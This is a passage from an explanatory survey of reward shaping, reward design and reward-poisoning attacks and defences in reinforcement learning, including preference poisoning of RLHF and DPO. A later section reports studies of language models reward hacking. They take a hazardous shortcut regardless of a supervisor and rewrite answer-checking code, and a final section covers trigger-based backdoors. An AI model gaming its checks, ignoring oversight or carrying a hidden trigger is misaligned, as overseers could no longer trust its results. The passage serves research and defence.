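The agent earns a bonus for reaching a state with a higher potential but loses it when it leaves. Suppose state 3 has a potential of 10/3 and every other state has a potential of 0. The step from state 2 to state 3 still earns a bonus of 3, but leaving state 3 in either direction now brings a penalty of 10/3. Each round trip from state 2 to state 3 is worth 3 − 0.9 × 10/3 = 0. Finishing from state 2 is worth 3 + 0.9 × (10 − 10/3) = 9, the same as with no bonus.

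This works for any potential function, because the added terms cancel along the agent's path, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's total changes by that amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some task.

The most helpful potentials are the optimal values of the states, which are 8.1, 9 and 10 in the original corridor. They produce these rewards:

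| State | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 |
| 3 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 |

The best move in the long run now also has the best immediate reward, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead, and in a sense the designer has given it the answer. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates come from the potentials.

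The drawback is that every state now has a reward, which Devidze and colleagues call a dense reward function. That hardly matters with three states, but a person would struggle to read or check a dense function for a large task.

### Choosing a few states to reward

ExpRD, the method in the explicable reward design paper, looks for a reward function that is nearly as helpful but non-zero in only a few states. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original. This invariance condition is weaker than what potential-based shaping guarantees, because some of the original optimal policies may stop being optimal. To enforce the condition, ExpRD requires the target action in each state to beat every suboptimal action by a margin equal to the gap between the best action and the best suboptimal one in the original task. In the corridor, the margins are 0.81,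 1.71 and 1.9.

Among the rewards that satisfy this condition, ExpRD looks for the most informative one. Imagine a learner that counts only the immediate reward and those of the next h steps. In the original corridor, it sees a difference between left and right only in state 3 if h = 0, in states 2 and 3 if h = 1, and in all three states if h = 2. Let δₕ(s, a) be the advantage of the target action over action a that this learner sees, and let δ*(s, a) be the full advantage in the original task. The version of the criterion used in the experiments adds up the shortfalls:

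I(R) = − Σ max(0, δ*(s, a) − δₕ(s, a))

The sum runs over all states, all suboptimal actions and a chosen set of horizons h. Its maximum is 0, and potential-based shaping with the optimal values reaches it.

The designer also sets a budget B, the number of states besides the goal that may carry a reward. In the corridor with B = 1 and only the horizon h = 0, the original reward has an informativeness of −0.81 − 1.71 = −2.52. Rewards in state 1 can remove the 0.81 and rewards in state 2 can remove the 1.71, so state 2 is the better choice. A penalty of 1.71 for moving left there is enough. A bonus of 1.71 for moving right would create the same immediate gap, but it would also make stepping back from state 3 more attractive. The gap in value between finishing and stepping back would shrink from 1.9 to 0.36, which violates the invariance condition unless the designer also penalises the step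 back.

Once the states are fixed, finding the best rewards for them is a concave maximisation problem with linear constraints, which standard solvers can handle. Choosing the states is harder, because 48 candidates and a budget of 5 give about 1.7 million combinations. ExpRD uses a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the state that raises informativeness most, which requires solving only about 230 problems. The designer can also give extra weight to states they already believe to be important.

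Devidze and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the greedy choice achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−c) of the best possible improvement. The theorem covers a version of the criterion with a small penalty on large rewards. The constant c depends on the problem's structure, and the guaranteed fraction is about 63% when c is 1 and about 10% when c is 0.1.

For large tasks, the researchers group similar states together, average the rewards and transitions within each group, and run ExpRD on the smaller task. Every state then gets the reward ExpRD designed for its group. If the grouping meets certain conditions, the resulting policies are close to optimal in the original task.

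### Results on two navigation tasks

The first test environment is a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in one corner and then moving right, and each action has a 10% chance of not moving it as intended. Devidze and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on each designed reward and measured its performance using the original reward, averaged over 40 runs.

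For comparison, they hand-crafted a reward from five subgoals, chosen by a score that favoured the entrances to the rooms. In these cells the optimal actions earned 1 and all others −1. Although every bonus favoured the optimal actions, the agent learned suboptimal behaviour, as it did in the corridor with the naive bonus. ExpRD fixed this by assigning different reward values to the same five subgoals. When ExpRD chose the states itself, it did about as well with only three.

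In the second environment, the agent moves along a line and has to pick up a key near one end before going to the goal at the other. Locations are continuous, so the researchers divided the line into 20 segments, which gives 40 grouped states because the agent can be in each segment with or without the key. With the original reward, the agent didn't learn the task at all. ExpRD with a budget of five grouped states made learning much faster, as did potential-based shaping. Picking up the key was among the actions ExpRD rewarded highly, and a human designer would probably have chosen to reward it too.

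### What the teacher must already know

ExpRD starts from the original reward and its optimal policies, so the teacher must solve the task before the agent begins learning. The method therefore makes most sense when the learner can't copy the solution. Devidze and colleagues mention students in educational games and training simulators, but they tested the method only on simulated agents.

The method also assumes that the original reward is correct. Invariance protects only against errors the designer introduces while reshaping the reward. If the original reward already makes it optimal for the robot to tip over its bin, ExpRD would help the robot learn to do so sooner.

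Sparseness, too, is only a proxy for interpretability. Five states with four actions each can have 20 different reward values, and a person may not see why the solver chose them. The researchers did not test whether people understand sparse rewards better.

They also did not test their suggestion that sparse rewards could help defend against poisoning because such rewards are easier to debug and verify. The suggestion is plausible for some attacks. If only six states should carry a reward, a change anywhere else is easy to spot. But checking which states carry a reward would not reveal an attack that changes only the size of the rewards in those six states.

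### Forbidding actions instead of prescribing a policy

Sometimes a designer knows what the agent must not do, even without a particular policy in mind. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, let the designer list forbidden actions in each state. In its simplest form, the problem is:

minimise ‖R̂ − R̄‖₂, subject to every policy that scores within ε of the best under R̂ being admissible

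An admissible policy takes no forbidden action in any state it visits. The full version also favors a high score under the original reward. The researchers call this a dual of reward poisoning because the designer steers the agent away from some actions instead of towards one policy.

In the earlier one-state example, the two problems have the same answer, because forbidding action a leaves only b. In larger tasks there can be exponentially many admissible policies, and the designer must find the one that can be induced at the lowest cost. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, and that it is also NP-hard to approximate the lowest cost to within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. Poisoning towards a single policy, by contrast, was a convex problem.

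The problem is hard because the change to the rewards must be small. A designer who accepts large changes can put a huge penalty on every forbidden action, and no optimal agent will take those actions if an admissible policy exists. Small changes matter to someone who pays for the incentives or wants to hide them. The hardness result is less of an obstacle for a designer who only wants a safe agent.

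The proposed algorithm starts from the admissible policy with the highest score under the original reward and computes how much the reward must change to induce it. It then tries ruling out that policy's action in one state at a time, and switches to the best remaining policy whenever that gives a better balance between a small reward change and a high score. On three small navigation tasks, this did at least as well as the alternatives that also kept the agent to admissible policies. In one task it steered the agent to a goal worth 5, although an admissible goal worth 10 was available, because the goal worth 5 required smaller changes to the reward.

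Unlike ExpRD, this approach lets the designer correct an original reward that omits something. For example, the robot's owner could forbid tipping the bin, but would have to think of that behavior first.

### Rewards that follow the learner

ExpRD fixes the reward function before training starts, so an agent that already handles one doorway well gets the same reward function as one that always goes wrong there. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, let the teacher observe the learner's current policy and update the rewards during training. They call the method ExpAdaRD.

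Its criterion compares each action with the learner's current average choice in the same state. The criterion is high when the designed reward is higher for actions that are better than that average, as measured under the target policy. States that both the learner and the target policy visit often get more weight. States where the learner already makes the right choice every time add nothing to the criterion.

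They prove that a learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward reaches an optimal policy in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, however many states there are. The theorem assumes that the teacher may reward every action in every state. With that freedom, a fixed potential-based reward would teach the same learner in one round, because the best action would already have the highest immediate reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adapting the rewards is better than fixing them.

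The experiments are better evidence for that, because they restrict the teacher. In a version of the rooms task, the teacher could set only one reward per action for each of ten regions. The learner used REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It learned much faster with ExpAdaRD than with ExpRD, and the advantage was larger for a group of learners that started with different bad habits at the doorways. A version of the key task gave similar results. The researchers caution that they used simple environments and that changing the rewards during training could make learning unstable.

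The thesis by Devidze also covers ExploRS, which needs no teacher. The agent designs its own reward as it learns:

R̂(s, a) = R̄(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + B(s)

R̄ is the original reward. R_φ is a learned reward, which the agent adjusts in the direction that would most improve its score under R̄ after the next policy update. B is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent visits a state more often. For example, it might fall from 1 to 0.1 after 99 visits.

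The learned reward and the bonus make up for each other's weaknesses. If the agent has never found any original reward, it has nothing to learn R_φ from, so the bonus keeps it exploring. A bonus alone can trap an agent in front of something endlessly novel, such as a television showing random noise. However, the formula doesn't guarantee invariance, and the learned rewards aren't chosen to be readable. Improvement is still measured by the original reward, so any error in that reward carries over.

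### When the original reward is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid tasks converted to text. In some tasks, the reward that the agent observes leaves out part of what the designer wanted, and a hidden reward measures the designer's actual goal. One task has a shortcut through a hazardous area and a supervisor who is sometimes absent. All four models they tested without further training preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one.

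In another task, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns rewards on tiles marked with arrows. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow tile, much like the agent in the corridor. Going back and forth is the best policy under the corridor's flawed reward, but in the boat race it was a poor strategy even by the reward the agent could see. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 on that reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07.

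Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the observed reward, which widened the gap between the observed and hidden rewards. They attribute this to poor exploration, because the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never found the safer one. Better exploration prompts and more precise credit assignment to individual actions did not solve the problem. More informative rewards might help an agent escape a loop like the one in the boat race, if a teacher already knows the better policy. Such rewards would not help with the hazardous shortcut unless the teacher also knew that the observed reward had left out the hazard.

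In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles together with the code that checks the answers. A model earned a reward of 1 if the check passed, whether it had solved the puzzle or rewritten the check. In the terms used for poisoning, the honest policy has no margin over the dishonest one, and whenever the model can't solve a puzzle, cheating earns more reward.

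Even so, six of the eight models trained directly on this reward did not learn to cheat. The researchers then tried fine-tuning models on about 15,600 examples written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, before training them on the reward. After both steps, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the six models that had not learned to cheat, cheated in 96% of cases in the final evaluation. The harm done by a flawed reward therefore depended heavily on what the model had learned beforehand.

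ExpRD's invariance condition would rule out such a reward, because cheating is optimal under it but not under the true reward. To apply the condition, though, the designer needs the true reward. For these puzzles, computing the true reward takes only a simple arithmetic check, which the designer can use directly for training.

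## How learners withstand poisoned rewards and poisoned preferences

An agent with poisoned rewards usually cannot look up the true ones, but it may be able to infer something about them if it knows how the attacker chose the changes. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) builds a defence on this idea. A journal version (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) covers more ways of measuring the attacker's cost.

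The attacker changes only the rewards, and keeps the sum of the squared changes as small as possible while making the target policy outperform all others by a margin. The agent knows this and the transition probabilities. It also knows the target policy, because that is the best policy under the poisoned rewards.

### Working backwards from the attack

An attacker who tampers as little as possible stops as soon as the target policy leads by the required margin. Any neighbour policy that the attacker had to push down therefore ends up exactly that margin behind the target.

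In the one-state example, the smallest attack by this measure splits the change evenly between the two actions, turning the true rewards of 1 for a and 0 for b into 0.45 and 0.55. Since a trails b by exactly the margin of 0.1, the agent should suspect that the attacker lowered a's reward and raised b's by the same amount, α. The true rewards would then be 0.45 + α for a and 0.55 − α for b. The agent can't determine α, which might be zero.

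The defence looks for the policy with the best worst case. If the agent chooses a with probability p, its true score is:

0.55 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1)

If p is below 1/2, a large α can make this score arbitrarily low. If p is 1/2 or more, the worst case is α = 0, and the score is then highest at p = 1/2. So the defended agent chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5. Without the defence, it would always choose b and earn 0. The best possible score is 1.

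For larger tasks, Banihashem and colleagues prove that the possible true rewards all have this form:

R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · (ψ′ − ψ†), with every α(s, a) ≥ 0

Here ψ† lists the share of time the target policy spends on each state-action pair, and ψ′ does the same for the neighbour that takes action a in state s. The sum runs over the neighbours that are exactly one margin behind the target policy.

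The agent then maximises its score under the poisoned reward R̂, but considers only policies whose own list ψ satisfies (ψ′ − ψ†) · ψ ≥ 0 for each of those neighbours. For such a policy, undoing the attack never lowers the score, so the agent's true score is at least its score under the poisoned reward. This is the main guarantee, and the agent can compute this lower limit from the rewards it sees. In the one-state example, both scores are 0.5. The calculation is a linear program and took 1.83 seconds on a laptop for a chain of 100 states.

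### How much of the loss the agent recovers

The guarantee doesn't bound how far the agent remains from the optimum. In an example with one state and seven actions, the attacker's target has a true reward of 3, and the two best actions have rewards of 10 and 9. The attacker raises the 3 to 8 and lowers the other two to 7. The defended agent chooses each of these three actions a third of the time and earns about 7.3, so it loses about 2.7 relative to the best action, compared with 7 for an undefended agent.

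With only two actions, the agent could do better than the defence by always choosing a. This policy would earn 1 in the example, and only 0.1 less than the optimal policy if nobody had tampered with the rewards. It fails the worst-case criterion because it guarantees only 0.45, while mixing guarantees 0.5. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that future work could instead use the shortfall from the optimal policy as the criterion.

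Changing the criterion would not remove the difficulty. When many actions are exactly one margin behind, the agent can't identify which was originally the best. The preprint proves that in some tasks no defence can do much better than halving the loss. If actions don't influence which state comes next, the proposed defence halves the loss, up to a term that depends on the margin and the number of states. If they do, the defended agent can lose more than an undefended one would, even though its true score stays above the guaranteed level.

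The guarantee also depends on what the agent knows about the attacker's cost. The best defence is easy to compute if the agent knows that the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes or the sum of their absolute values. If it knows only that the cost belongs to a family of norms that includes both, some guarantee remains, but finding the best defence is NP-hard.

If the attacker minimises only its largest change, some tasks allow no guarantee. Suppose that action b appears to earn 0.55 and three other actions appear to earn 0.45. The attacker may have lowered one excellent action by a large amount and raised the other three by the same amount, since this doesn't increase its largest change. The agent doesn't know which action the attacker lowered, and it must choose at least one of the three candidates no more than a third of the time. If that candidate is the excellent action, the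 agent spends most of its time on actions that may be arbitrarily bad.

### Choosing the margin

The agent needs only an upper limit on the attacker's margin, not its exact value, because after an attack the smallest gap between the target and a neighbour equals the true margin. If an attack took place, setting the limit too high does no harm.

Setting the assumed margin too low removes the protection. Suppose the agent assumes that the margin is at most 0.05 and sees rewards of 0.45 and 0.55. An attacker with such a small margin would have no reason to create a gap of 0.1, so the agent concludes that the rewards are genuine, chooses b and earns 0.

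A high limit reduces the agent's reward when nobody has poisoned the rewards. If the true rewards are 0.45 and 0.55, the defended agent still chooses the two actions equally often and averages 0.5 instead of 0.55. The loss is small here, but it grows with the gap between the two rewards. With true rewards of 0 and 10 and a limit of 20, the agent would again choose equally and average 5 instead of 10.

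Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on the nine-state navigation task and on a grid world with 18 states and four actions. In the navigation task, the attacker's target policy has a true score of −0.26 and the optimal policy scores 0.45. In the grid world, they score −1.75 and −0.70. Whenever the agent's limit was at least as high as the attacker's margin, the defence scored well above the target policy. The paper plots the defence's scores as colours, on scales marked up to 0.30 for the navigation task and −0.8 for the grid world.

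The defence still helped when random noise was added to the rewards. Noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, because it changes the exact gaps the agent uses to recognise suspicious actions. Accepting approximate gaps made the defence more robust to noise, but could lower its score when there was none. An agent that estimates its rewards from experience would face the same problem, since its estimates are never exact.

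### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows the agent's limit can exceed it. If the agent allows for margins up to 0.2, the attacker can aim for 0.3 and change each reward by 0.65. The agent then sees 0.35 and 0.65, takes them as genuine and earns 0. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the resulting contest between attacker and agent to future work. They point out that a larger margin requires the attacker to change the rewards more, but in this example each change is only 18% larger than before.

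In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) study reward poisoning as a repeated game between an attacker and a defender. Each round has new true rewards. The attacker picks a margin and poisons the rewards, while the defender picks a margin to assume and computes a policy. The defender then learns that policy's true score. The attacker sees the policy, the assumed margin and the probabilities the defender used to choose that margin.

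The first method uses Exp3, a standard algorithm that tries options at random and gradually favours those that have performed well. The benchmark is to always assume the single margin that would have worked best in hindsight. Over T rounds, the method's total shortfall against this benchmark grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. No method can improve on that rate if the true rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. A second method does better when the true rewards vary at random around a fixed average and the defender sees both those rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round.

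In the navigation task, the defender chose among 20 possible margins over 10,000 rounds. The shortfall kept rising steadily for an undefended agent and for one that always assumed a margin of 0.5. The defender that used Exp3 to choose the margin settled on a good choice much sooner than an agent that ignored the poisoned rewards and used Exp3 to choose directly among all 512 deterministic policies.

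This makes the choice of margin less of a guess, but it requires an untampered report of the true score after every round, which an agent lacks if all its feedback comes through the attacker. The defender must also know the method of attack. Nika and colleagues prove that if the attacker can switch methods without the defender knowing, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

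### Limiting how much data the attacker can change

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the attacker can change a limited part of the training data. They assume nothing about its goal or which changes it would rather avoid. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each a complete run of the task.

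The method adds random noise during training, following a technique called differential privacy. The purpose of differential privacy is to prevent a trained model from revealing much about any single record. If a few records have little influence on the trained policy, then a few poisoned records also have little influence. One form of the resulting guarantee is:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−κ) · (J(clean) − bδ)

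J is the expected total reward of a policy trained on the poisoned or the clean data, and b is the highest total reward possible. The numbers κ and δ measure how far the attacker's changes can shift the result of training. More noise makes them smaller, and more poisoned trajectories make them larger. If κ is 0.5 and δ is negligible, a policy that would average 16 after clean training will average at least 9.7 after poisoned training.

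In the Atari game Freeway, Liu and colleagues could guarantee that the agent would lose less than half its reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, or about 70 out of 976. In Breakout the figure was 2.05%, or about 75 out of 3,648. The noise added for this defence lowers performance even when there is no attack. With one of the learning algorithms, it reduced the average score in Freeway from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9, and at the highest noise level it reduced the score in Breakout from 385 to 268.

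The two defences cover different attacks. Changing the reward for a common action throughout the data alters nearly every trajectory, far more than the certificate allows. The defence by Banihashem and colleagues can handle changes of any size, but only from an attacker who minimises a known objective. The certificate also starts from a policy trained on clean data, so it describes how robust the training procedure is and cannot be used to check whether a suspicious dataset has already been poisoned.

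### Learning from poisoned preferences

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons between two responses, because comparisons are easier to collect than numerical scores. An attacker can add false comparisons to the data. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) work out how many the attacker needs to bring the learner's policy close to a target policy.

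They use the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward r and the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

When two responses have equal rewards, people choose each one half the time. They prefer the first response 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

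Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains a policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy, which is usually the model before this training. A larger value of the parameter β keeps the new policy closer to the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This is possible because, for any reward r, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). The differences in reward between responses can therefore be calculated from the two policies' probabilities.

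For RLHF with no clean data, the number of comparisons the attacker needs is at most:

n = λ‖ω†‖² / 0.278, rounded up

Here ω† is a vector of reward weights that leads the learner to the target policy, and ‖ω†‖ is its length. λ sets the penalty on large weights when the learner fits the reward model. With λ = 1 and a length of 2, 15 comparisons are enough. If the learner ignores the reference policy, the weights must make the target beat each of its neighbours by a margin, as in reward poisoning, and the bound grows with the square of that margin. If the learner uses a reference policy, the weights must also be large enough to move the learner from that policy to the target.

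With clean data, the bound has an extra term proportional to the number of clean comparisons, because the attacker's comparisons have to outweigh them. If the clean data already lead the learner to the target, the attacker doesn't need to add any comparisons.

### Whether DPO is harder to poison than RLHF

For DPO, the number of comparisons the attacker needs depends on the distance between the target and reference policies' parameters. Let d be this distance minus the error the attacker tolerates. With no clean data, the attacker needs about λd²/0.278 comparisons. With n̄ clean comparisons, the attacker needs at least about λd²/0.278 − n̄.

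Nika and colleagues combine this lower bound with the upper bound for RLHF and conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the reference policy. Under attack, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy.

If there are too many clean comparisons, the lower bound for DPO falls to zero or below and becomes vacuous. With λ = 1 and d = 10, this happens at 360 clean comparisons. With 10,000 and the same λ, d would have to be at least 53 to keep the bound above zero. Nika and colleagues do not consider this requirement restrictive, because an attacker's target often differs greatly from the reference policy. But whether the difference is large enough depends on λ and the size of the dataset.

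The result also depends on β. If rewards and policies use the same features, the length of the reward weight vector needed for RLHF is β times the distance between the policies. As that distance grows, the guaranteed ratio of comparisons needed to poison DPO to those needed to poison RLHF rises towards about 1/β². This limit is 100 when β is 0.1 but only 1 when β is 1, so at β = 1 the bound does not show that DPO is harder to poison. Part of DPO's apparent advantage arises because RLHF penalises large reward weights, while DPO penalises distance from the reference policy's parameters.

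These results are theoretical and depend on strong assumptions: the attacker knows the whole environment, rewards are linear in known features, and policies are log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability is linear in features up to a normalising constant. Another assumption is that the attacker can construct a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. Real responses have to be readable text, so an attacker may not find a suitable pair. The comparison with DPO covers only tasks with a single decision, such as one response to one prompt.

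### Clean data can make poison stronger

Clean data generally make the attacker's work harder in these bounds, but experiments on fine-tuning show that they can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the models learned a hidden behaviour that appeared mainly when the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers suggest that the clean examples help the model connect the behaviour with the trigger instead of with the task as a whole.

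These findings don't contradict the bounds for RLHF and DPO, because the experiments used ordinary fine-tuning examples rather than preference comparisons, and the behaviour depended on a trigger. But they mean that someone who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may find nothing wrong, then create the hidden behaviour by mixing that batch with clean data.
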